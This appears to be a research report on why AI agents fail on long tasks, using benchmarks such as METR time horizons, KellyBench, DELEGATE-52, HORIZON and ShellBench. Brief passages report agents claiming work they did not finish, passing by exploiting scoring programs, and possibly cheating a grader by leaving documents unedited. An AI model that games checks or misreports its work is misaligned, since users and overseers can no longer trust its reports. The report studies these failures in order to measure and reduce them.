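This curve crosses 80% at about 0.5 hours and 50% at about 3.4 hours, so the ratio is 0.15. Damage does not compound in this example, because an agent still working on a given task in the fifth hour is as likely to fail in that hour as it was in the first. Yet the hazard calculated from the combined curve falls from about 0.5 an hour at the start to less than 0.02 at five hours, because by then almost all the runs on hard tasks have failed and nearly all the surviving runs are on easy ones.

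The 80% horizon is about 22 hours for the easy tasks and 13 minutes for the hard ones, so the overall figure of half an hour doesn't describe either group. Zhao reports that an analysis by Jonas Moss gives each task its own difficulty and separates success on a typical task from average success over all tasks. This distinction changes METR's 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

Repeated runs are good evidence that difficulty varies. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every task near its horizon, six independent runs would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of those tasks. In METR's data, the outcomes matched on about two thirds of them. Zhao also cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

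Length can be a poor guide to difficulty. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* pointed out that Opus 4.5 solved a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of those between four and 16 hours. There are few tasks in these ranges, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Whether the hazard changes during a run

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, the Weibull curve:

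S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale and k describes how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord reports that the estimates clustered around 0.6 for agents, while the value for people was about 0.37. The agents' value changed little over the years, and their horizons grew because the hazard fell by the same proportion at every point in a task.

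A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of 0.15, and Ord accepted that the result contradicted his constant-hazard model. Compared with that model, the new curve predicts that agents succeed more often on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and less often on shorter ones. People have a lower k, so a person would succeed more often on very long tasks than an agent with the same 50% horizon. Ord still found Opus 4.5 puzzling, because its ratio was unusually low but its fitted k was similar to that of other agents.

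In a November 2026 preprint, Zhao disputes the conclusion that the hazard falls during a run. When its ratio is one quarter or less, METR's standard curve is mathematically identical to an average over tasks that each have a constant hazard. It is also compatible with hazards that rise within every task. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazards, a Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53. Hamilton's values could therefore come from agents whose hazard falls during a run, or from a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

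Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−λt) × e^(−λt), or e^(−2λt). That equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard, and this still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks. In the example above, two runs both succeed on 56% of one-hour tasks, and a single run succeeds on 56% of two-hour tasks. If the hazard changes within tasks, a single run matches the two-run success rate on tasks more than twice as long when the hazard falls, and less than twice as long when it rises.

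For the most capable models, Zhao's median estimate of the matching task's length is about 1.3 times the original on METR's first suite and 1.4 times on the expanded one, which suggests a rising hazard. For all five leading models in the first suite, the 95% intervals exclude a constant hazard, even when Zhao compares only runs from different batches to avoid faults shared by runs launched together. No model's interval in the main analyses indicates a falling hazard.

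The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. On the expanded suite, that evidence disappears when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that the mix of difficulty doesn't change with task length, and it treats a short task as equivalent to the first part of a long one. If longer tasks are harder for agents from the beginning, the data would look the same even if the hazard didn't change during a run. An experiment that stopped the same task at several points and repeated each version could distinguish the two explanations, but METR's data contain each task at only one length.

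This uncertainty matters most when a job requires high reliability. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He notes that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long.

### What would make agents succeed on longer tasks

If agents fail mainly through scattered mistakes, they can handle longer tasks by making fewer mistakes or repairing more of them. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets an agent complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, and repairing nine out of ten mistakes can have the same effect. An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs none of its mistakes has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. To do this, it has to notice its mistakes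 before they spoil later work.

Whether to split a long job among several agents depends on how the hazard, or failure rate, changes as the job goes on. If it rises because errors accumulate in the agent's history, a fresh agent that starts from checked work should do better. *On economics of A(S)I agents*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes a falling hazard and argues that splitting a long plan is strictly worse than letting one agent retry, because each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate. But if the hazard only appears to fall because tasks vary in difficulty, an agent that has worked for five hours without failing probably has an easy task, and a fresh agent would find that task equally easy.

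Mixed difficulty also limits how much retrying helps. In the two-group example, a single run succeeds on about 48% of five-hour tasks. If every task had a 48% chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 86% of the time. With the mixture, that falls to 51%, because the easy tasks were already likely to succeed and the hard ones almost always fail again.

Greater care on the easy tasks helps little here too. Halving their hazard raises the 50% horizon from 3.4 to 3.9 hours and leaves the 80% horizon at half an hour. Halving the hazard of the hard tasks raises the 50% horizon to 5.8 hours and the 80% horizon to one hour. If those tasks are hard because the agent lacks some ability, it has to acquire that ability to lower their hazard. In the training-run example, an agent that never checks what else changed between the two weeks will keep blaming the learning rate, however carefully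 it edits the code.

GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon suggest that both kinds of improvement are needed. On a third of the tasks, some runs succeeded and others failed, so fewer slips or better recovery could make success more consistent. Every run failed on another third, where GPT-5 probably needed a new ability.

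## How long runs go wrong: plans, memory and damaged work

A success rate doesn't show what happened in the runs that failed. To find out, researchers read the trajectories, or have a language model read them, and sort the failures by cause. Their lists of causes vary, but for long runs most of the entries come down to three breakdowns:

- The plan is poor, or the agent has a good plan and doesn't carry it out.
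- The agent loses track of its goal or of facts it learned earlier in the run.
- The agent damages the material it is working on, and later steps build on the damaged version.

The invented agent that blamed the learning rate could fail in all three ways. Its plan doesn't include checking for other differences between the two weeks, compaction may remove the line about the restart, and a careless edit to the scoring script would spoil every later comparison.

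### Plans that agents don't carry out

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a simulated betting account for the 2023–24 season of English football's Premier League. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, places its bets, and then receives the results and new player statistics. It also has decades of earlier results and can write and revise a program that predicts matches. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

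Five models played the season five times each, and all five lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost 7.9% of its starting balance, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2% and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Three of the 25 runs made a profit and six ended with nothing.

The benchmark takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much to bet. If a bet wins with probability p and pays a profit of r pounds for each pound staked, the rule sets the stake as this fraction of the bettor's money:

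f = p − (1 − p) / r

With a 50% chance of winning and a profit of £1.20 per pound staked, the stake is 8.3% of the balance. If the true chance is 45%, the formula gives a negative number, so the bettor shouldn't bet. Because a small error in the estimated chance matters so much, careful bettors stake only a fraction of the amount the formula gives.

Almost every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many didn't use it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function that staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, but its betting loop never called the function because the agent repeatedly made formatting errors in its tool calls. The run ended when the agent accidentally bet 98% of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton. The bet was about £114,000, on a scale where every agent starts with £100,000. In seven of the 25 runs, the agent wrote code for the Kelly rule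 but never used it when betting.

Other agents diagnosed a fault and left it in place. In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own work. In each, it correctly blamed its losses on assuming a fixed 25% chance of a draw and giving too much weight to home advantage, but it didn't act on the critiques. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its program's apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible and followed the program anyway. The instructions may have encouraged this, because Grady and colleagues had threatened to ban agents that didn't follow a rules-based strategy, though agents were free to improve their rules. The threat was meant to stop the models from betting on results they remembered from training.

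Agents that kept updating their programs and strategies lost 11.1% on average, while those that never did lost 70.0%. The stronger models adapted more, so their general ability may account for some of the gap.

The losses alone are weak evidence of bad planning. The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%, and an AI researcher who spent a week on the same problem lost 4.3%. A specialist in football models gained 5.1%, but his own model estimated a 38% chance that he would lose money. One season is also a small sample. But the rules allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that couldn't beat the bookmakers could have kept nearly all its money. GPT-5.4 worked this out in one run and bet pennies for the rest of the season. The agents in the six runs that ended with nothing could therefore have avoided losing everything, however hard football is to predict.

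### Losing the goal or the facts

In another run, Kimi K2.5 wrote six "final season summary" documents before the season ended. Its balance fell from about £67,700 at the first summary to £15,700 at the last, and it placed no bets for about 18 matchdays because it had concluded that the run was over. One tool call would have shown it the next fixtures. Agents declared the task complete too early in eight of the 25 runs.

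An agent can lose a fact in two ways. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory limitation" for information that has dropped out of the context window or that a summary has left out, and "catastrophic forgetting" for information that is still in the window but no longer affects what the agent does. For example, an agent told at the start never to touch the payments database might, hours later, propose a clean-up that includes it, even though the instruction is still in its prompt.

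The difference matters because more memory can't fix inattention. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, cites a 2025 study of agents that use websites. The agents' success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history of interactions, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. They failed mostly by losing track of the original objective and getting stuck in loops.

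### Damage that builds up in documents

An agent can have a sensible plan and remember its instructions, yet still damage the work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The three Microsoft researchers collected real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and Python programming.

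The researchers chose edits that a second instruction can reverse, because marking thousands of edited documents by hand would have been slow. In one task, the model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into a separate file for each category of expense, and a new session then merges the files into one list in date order. A perfect model would recover the original. The main experiment chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and nobody corrects the document along the way.

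For each field, a program converts the original and the final version into structured data and compares them. In a recipe, for example, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not affect the score, while changing it to 800 g lowers the score sharply. The table gives average scores for four of the 19 models. A sudden loss is a drop of at least ten points in one round trip.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a sudden loss |
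|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The three leading models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was half. The averages fell smoothly, but the scores for individual documents usually didn't. A model would complete several round trips almost perfectly and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These sudden losses accounted for about 80% of the total damage. Weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas the leading models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which are harder to spot.

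If every round trip had lost the same proportion of the content as the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have kept 72% of it and Claude Opus 4.6 only 55%. Both kept more, probably because the damage was concentrated in difficult documents while many others stayed intact. The previous section described the same mixture of easy and hard tasks in METR's data.

Short tests can miss these differences between models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 scored 48% and Kimi K2.5 scored 64%.

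The results also depended heavily on the field. Laban and colleagues count a model as ready for a field if it keeps at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did better with structured, repetitive formats, such as chess games and descriptions of molecules, than with recipes and fiction. Splitting, merging and other edits that reorganise a whole document caused more damage than local changes.

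Laban and colleagues connect the good results in programming to the checkable rewards available for training in that field. Their scoring programs could provide such rewards in other fields, but the researchers warn that a model might learn to cheat, for example by leaving the document unedited or by keeping a copy of the original to make the reverse edit easy.

When Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, all four did worse, by six points on average. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. In principle, tools should reduce the damage, because a search-and-replace command leaves the rest of a file alone, but the models often rewrote whole files instead of making small changes with code. The tools also filled the context with extra text. GPT-5.4 ran code much more often than GPT-4.1, and its score dropped less with the tools.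 The harness was basic, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the more elaborate software in commercial coding agents.

### Counting the causes

These cases don't show how common each breakdown is. Wang and colleagues tried to measure that in April 2026 with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks in a controlled way. They define length as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need, so repeating a failed click 50 times doesn't make a task longer. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

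The researchers started from tasks that agents could already do. For websites and operating systems, they kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini solved every time in a first run. They lengthened operating-system and database tasks by adding necessary steps, such as permission checks. For websites and simulated robot arms, they joined several separate tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, produced 3,132 trajectories, of which 1,995 failed.

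| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% |

Success rates on website tasks fell sharply when the tasks were made only slightly longer, while those on operating-system and database tasks held up at greater lengths. In the robot tasks, the GPT model's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks got longer. If two independent tasks each had a 93% chance of success, both would succeed 86% of the time, so joining tasks seems to have made them harder than doing them separately.

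The design of the robot test explains part of this. The agent had to write its whole plan before the simulator carried it out, so it couldn't see the result of one movement before choosing the next. Almost any failure in such a test is a planning error. In the operating-system tasks, where the agent saw the output of each command, the causes were more varied. Misread or unclear instructions accounted for 25.9% of those failures, problems with the environment for 17.3% and memory limitations for 15.1%.

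A language model assigned the causes, because reading almost 2,000 failed runs by hand would have taken too long. Wang and colleagues gave it seven categories: planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment, false assumptions, memory limitation, catastrophic forgetting, and the accumulation of earlier errors. They tested the method on 40 runs with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between two judges with the agreement expected by chance:

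κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Two human experts reached 0.61 with each other, and the model reached 0.84 with one of them. If chance agreement were 30%, these values would correspond to agreement on 73% and 89% of runs. This agreement is reasonably good, but 40 runs across seven categories are too few to show whether the model recognises the rarer categories.

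Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Readers can't check this from their figures, which break errors down by domain and model but not by task length. The accumulation of earlier errors, which they consider typical of long tasks, accounts for only 0.1% of the operating-system failures and none in the other domains. It may be undercounted, because a run that starts with a bad plan and then builds on it could be labelled a planning error.

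The exact shares deserve little weight. Planning errors make up about 51% of all failures when added up by domain, but 57% when added up by model. One chart's caption also attributes the same counts to older models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But planning errors are the most common cause of failure in every domain and for both models, so that ranking probably holds for these agents. The other causes varied a lot between models. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of the GPT model's failures but only 2.2% of the Claude model's. The environment was involved in 32.5% of the Claude model's failures.

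*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, draws on a larger collection of trajectories and divides failures differently. The researchers analysed about 10,000 trajectories from four existing benchmarks and seven models, which ranged from small Qwen3 models to GPT-5.4 Mini. They sorted failures by the ability the agent lacked, with one group for actions and plans, one for monitoring how the work is going, and one for judging the outcome. They found that some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families.

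How researchers categorize failures affects which remedy looks right. Kimi K2.5's unused betting function could count as a planning error in HORIZON. In TRACE it could count as a monitoring failure, because the agent had a sound plan but didn't check that its program followed it. Wang and colleagues recommend better planning methods, checks on plans during the run, and memory that reminds the agent of earlier constraints. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend training that gives agents feedback on individual steps.

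### What the remedies fix

A larger context window keeps early text from dropping out, but it doesn't ensure that the agent uses that text, and it can let in more irrelevant material. The documents in DELEGATE-52 came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related files that the task didn't require (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Without those files, GPT-5.4's score after 20 edits rose from 71.5% to 77.8%, though the difference after two edits was only 0.4 points. Document size had a stronger effect. GPT-5.4 kept 91.4% of the content in documents with 1,000 tokens and 59.9% in those with 10,000, although both sizes fit easily into its window.

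Written notes can preserve a fact or a plan when the earlier text is gone, but an agent may not act on them, as GLM-5's three accurate critiques show. There is better evidence for keeping more of the agent's own reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the model's results on a test in which agents have to work out how unfamiliar environments function. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations.

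The model was the same in both tests, so its memory between steps probably explains most of the gap. The comparison is imperfect, because the two runs used different reasoning settings and the better harness changed two things at once. It still shows that a failure to remember can come from the software around a model, which is easier to change than the model. It doesn't show that the same harness would help in a messy office or a research project.

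Summaries shorten the history but may leave out something important, and they can also add clutter. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which software agents in long conversations reread files they had already processed, repeated failed tool calls and wrote redundant summaries that took up more of the context. Context-Folding, a method also proposed in 2025, is meant to keep such clutter out of the main history. The agent works on a subtask in a separate branch, then returns to the main task with only a short summary of the result.

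Subagents apply the same idea. Each works in its own context window and reports back to a main agent. This keeps failed attempts and irrelevant text away from the main agent, but it doesn't protect the material they share. In DELEGATE-52, every edit took place in a new session with no earlier conversation, much as if a series of subagents had passed a document along. The leading models still lost a quarter of the content, because each session started from a document that already contained the earlier errors. Dividing work among agents also requires coordination, and Albayaydh and colleagues report that this effort often cancels the benefit.

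Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the work at earlier stages, let an agent return to the version before a bad edit. They would suit the pattern in DELEGATE-52, where a few bad edits caused most of the loss. But a person or a program has to notice the bad edit first. In software, a failed test may reveal it. In a set of accounts, a harness could check that a reorganisation hasn't changed the number of entries or their total, though this wouldn't catch an expense in the wrong category. These benefits are inferred from where the losses occurred, and experiments would have to measure how large they are.

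Outside help has improved poor plans more than extra memory has. Albayaydh and colleagues trace results on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which agents arrange multi-day trips under many constraints. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6% of the time, and stronger reasoning models reached about 10%. Reasoning models combined with separate programs that checked and criticised the plans reached about 65%. Such programs depend on constraints that somebody can write down, such as a budget or a museum's opening hours.

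KellyBench reports a similar result for a less clearly defined task. Grady and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 more than 30 research papers on football prediction and betting, and also tried it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. Neither change improved its results. They then showed it the criteria experts used to rate the agents' strategies. Its score on those criteria rose from 29.5% to 55.0%, and it lost an average of 0.7% over three runs. The criteria supplied much of the plan the agent had failed to make for itself, though it still didn't follow all of them. The financial improvement is uncertain with so few runs.

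Giving agents more computation is a less dependable remedy. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2026 test of ten leading agents in which neither reasoning for longer nor choosing among several attempts reliably improved the results. Longer reasoning stopped helping as the context filled up, and the agents often failed to identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

### How quickly these results may date

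Most of the models in these studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, and performance on this kind of work has improved quickly. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o kept 14.7% of document content after 20 edits, while a version of GPT-5.4 from 16 months later kept 71.5%. But GPT-5.4 fell below 60% when the test continued to 100 edits, so a better score at one length doesn't mean the damage has stopped.

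The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 result suggests that GPT-6 Astra can keep track of what it has learned when the harness supports it. Progress on ordinary computer work looks slower. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These overall scores don't show whether Astra forgets less or plans better.

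## Errors agents do not notice, and results that vary between runs

An error that an agent doesn't notice takes more work to deal with than a visible failure, because a person has to check the correct results too to find it.

Suppose a job takes a person an hour to do and 15 minutes to check, and an agent gets 90 out of 100 such jobs right. If the ten failures are visible, a person redoes them in ten hours. If they are hidden, the person must first spend 25 hours checking all 100 results, which brings the total to 35 hours. With an agent that gets 99 right, the person's time falls from ten hours to one if failures are visible, but only from 35 hours to 26 if they are hidden.

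Hidden errors also spread to later work. In the training-run example, the team's notes would now list the learning rate as the cause, and the next agent to read them would start from that mistaken diagnosis.

Errors of this kind arise in at least three ways:

- Nobody stated the requirement. A person who plans a parent's afternoon leaves time for the school run without being told to, but an agent may not.
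- The work passes its tests, yet nobody can use it as it stands.
- The agent reports that it has finished something it did not finish, or never did.

More testing can expose unusable work, but it doesn't reveal a requirement that neither the agent nor the test's author thought of. A false report from the agent can be the easiest error to catch, because checking the files may be enough.

### Everyday tasks

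*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the kind of errand people give a personal assistant. The researchers grouped more than 10 million requests that users had agreed to share, and developers built 100 tasks around the common types. Most tasks put the agent in a workspace of emails, calendars, receipts and chat logs, with a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or contradictory. The request is typically about 43 words long.

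Twelve models attempted each task in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, three times at each level. One model didn't run in one of the harnesses, so there were 531 runs per task and 53,100 in total. A program grades ten of the tasks. For the other 90, a model (GPT-6.1 Sol) checks the agent's work against a list of criteria written for the task, and a run fails if it misses any of them.

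GPT-6 Astra had the best average, 62.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 (61.9%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (61.4%) came close behind. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, passed 18.8%. The harness made much less difference, with averages between 42.9% and 45.2%. (Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which had the highest average by a hair.)

In one task, a work call conflicts with a child's school pick-up between 3:45 and 4:10 p.m. To pass, the agent's plan had to cover the pick-up and arrange a backup in time. If it couldn't, the user was not to take the call. The agent failed this criterion in 422 of the 531 runs (79.5%). Answers that didn't mention the pick-up also failed, so the figure doesn't measure how many plans contradicted it. But an omission is hard for the user to notice, because the plan can still look complete.

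In another task, agents reconciled freight charges. In 214 runs (40.3%), they recommended a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total, or a payment for May that included charges from June. An answer that did not address the payment would not have counted as a failure, so nearly all of these runs explicitly stated a wrong payment. The agents only made recommendations, so no money was paid.

Agents also missed requirements that the user had spelled out. A third task asks for a restaurant that suits a group of four, along with the exact files that settled the budget and timing. The agent picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs, but in 331 it failed only because it didn't name all the files. The full list would let the user check the recommendation in a minute instead of searching the folders again, though a user might forgive its omission.

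The strict grading partly explains the low scores. When Koc and colleagues dropped the criteria about naming sources and rejecting outdated information, Astra's score rose to 74.7%, but a quarter of its runs still failed for other reasons. The reviewers also considered difficulty when they selected tasks, using trial runs by two of the models to judge it. The score therefore does not estimate how often an assistant gets an average errand right.

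Of the 26,151 runs that met every criterion for correctness, 9.9% broke a safety criterion. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a time for a clinic appointment, and the agent fails if it mentions the entry in its reply to the clinic, because that would do harm even if the appointment were right.

### Code that passes its tests

Software has better automatic checks than most work, so it is a good place to measure what those checks miss. METR has twice compared tests with human review.

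METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The model did not see the tests, and its code passed them in 38% of runs (±19 points). METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed, and found none good enough to add to the project without changes.

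All four submissions that passed lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, two had other quality problems, and one didn't do what the issue asked. The researchers estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work took. This is a rough guess from four cases, and the reviewers weren't the projects' own maintainers (the people who decide which changes to accept).

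The second study, by METR (2026), fixed several of these weaknesses. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The changes addressed issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. These issues were small, and the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average.

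Maintainers disagree with each other and with their own earlier decisions, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the models, the score from maintainers was 24 points below the score from tests. The tests rarely failed an acceptable change. In a sample of failed changes, the maintainers found an acceptable one for only one issue in 27.

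Some of the rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. In others, the change broke different code or didn't fix the problem at all. Newer models shifted the balance:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem.
- Claude Opus 4 turned many failures of the tests into changes whose only fault was quality.
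- Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly wrote better code.
- GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

The gap looks larger when expressed as a time horizon. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions.

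METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

Some later evidence suggests that the gap persists. In *SWE-Gate*, Li (2026) built 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects and gave four models explicit constraints taken from real reviewers' comments. Of 644 repairs that passed the functional tests, 221 (34%) broke the constraints. Because the agents were given these constraints, unstated requirements can't be the whole explanation for the gap.

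Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, are broken. In one example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for a single space and the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked too little and passed incomplete solutions. OpenAI had already dropped SWE-bench Verified in February because of flawed tests and leaked answers, as it explained in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). METR's study therefore compares human reviewers with an imperfect set of tests, though tests of that quality are common in working software too.

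### Reports of work that was not done

An agent can falsely report that it has completed a task without intending to deceive. It may have issued a command and never checked the result, or a tool may have returned a success message when nothing happened. Compaction can shorten "tried to upload the file" to "uploaded the file", and the agent then treats the upload as done in every later step. An agent that passes by exploiting the scoring program, as some did in METR's evaluations, also presents unfinished work as finished.

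How a false report can be caught depends on what the agent's record contains. If the trajectory shows a failed test but the closing message says that all tests passed, a program or a second model can find the contradiction by reading both. If the agent never ran the test, the record contains no result to check the message against, so somebody has to run the test. KellyBench had both kinds of false report. Anyone who read Kimi K2.5's code could have seen that its betting function was unused, but the model would have needed one more tool call to learn that the season wasn't over.

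The crudest case is a run that delivers nothing. Koc and colleagues counted 711 such runs in ShellBench, or 1.3% of the total, concentrated in a few pairings of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full left no files in 18.9% of its runs in Claude Code but in none of its runs in Codex or Pi, so the model was able to produce them. A harness could catch this by checking the output folder before it accepts the closing message. ShellBench grades only the work, so it doesn't count how often agents claimed more in their closing messages than they had done. Such a count would be useful because users often read only the message.

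### The same task, run again

So far this report has treated each run as a pass or a fail, but a user who gives an agent the same job every week wants to know whether it will pass every time.

If an agent succeeds on every task with the same probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of k successes in a row is p^k. At GPT-6 Astra's average success rate of 62.5%, an agent should succeed in all three of three runs 24.4% of the time (0.625³) and in at least one of them 94.7% of the time (1 − 0.375³).

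The measured figures are 48.8% and 75.1%. Both refer to three runs with the same task, harness and effort level. Together with the average, they fix the whole distribution:

| Successes in three runs | If every task had the same p | Measured for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| One | 26.4% | 11.5% |
| Two | 43.9% | 14.8% |
| Three | 24.4% | 48.8% |

Astra is twice as consistent as the formula predicts, but it also fails completely about five times as often as predicted. Both results occur because the tasks vary in difficulty, as they also did in METR's repeated runs. If tasks have different success rates p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance of k successes in a row is the average of the p^k values, which is always higher than the k-th power of the average p.

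For example, suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and 25% of the time on the other half. Its average is 62.5%, the same as Astra's. In three runs, it succeeds every time on (1 + 0.25³)/2 = 50.8% of tasks and at least once on 78.9%, close to what Koc and colleagues measured. The gap between the simple formula and the agent's actual results widens with more runs. For ten successes in a row, the formula gives 0.9% of tasks, while this agent would manage it on half.

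However, the simple formula is correct when a user needs an agent to complete ten different tasks drawn at random. The chance that it completes all ten is 0.625^10, or 0.9%, because a task the agent always gets right can't make up for one that it usually gets wrong. An agent's consistency on one task is therefore little guide to how it will do on a project with many parts.

Because of this mixture, one trial run also helps predict the next. Going by the figures in the table, Astra's next run on a task succeeds about 86% of the time after a success, but only 23% of the time after a failure. A user who can recognise a success therefore needs only a few tries to tell which jobs are worth delegating. If errors are hidden, the user has to check the trial runs carefully to do this.

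Some of the variation may come from the grading. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, notes that the judge graded each run only once and could have graded it differently a second time. MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks in Mac applications, avoids this problem by using a fixed script to inspect the final state of the machine. According to Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026), the best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times. The results therefore varied between tries on about 27% of tasks, about the same share as for Astra on ShellBench, so an inconsistent judge is probably not the main cause.

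The harness affects consistency too. Astra passed all three runs on 54.7% of tasks in Codex and 37.7% in Claude Code.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

Many people worry that agents' average scores are rising quickly while their reliability barely improves. The 2026 evidence on this is mixed, and none of it is strong.

ShellBench points against the worry. All twelve models ran within the same two weeks, so they can't show a trend over time, but the stronger ones weren't lagging in consistency:

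| Model | Average pass rate | All three runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 37.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% |

Between Opus 5.5 and Astra, the average rises by 15.5 points and the share of tasks passed every time rises by 19.4. The second figure rises more partly because it starts lower and both must reach 100% together. Between successive models from one company, it could still rise more slowly than the average, which is the lag people worry about.

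METR's study of code review suggests the opposite, though it measures whether code is acceptable, not whether runs agree. The maintainers' scores rose by 9.6 fewer points a year than the test scores (standard error 5.5). When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), so it could easily be zero. METR calls this weak evidence. The low ratios of 80% to 50% time horizons also suggest a lag, though METR's curve-fitting accounts for some of it.

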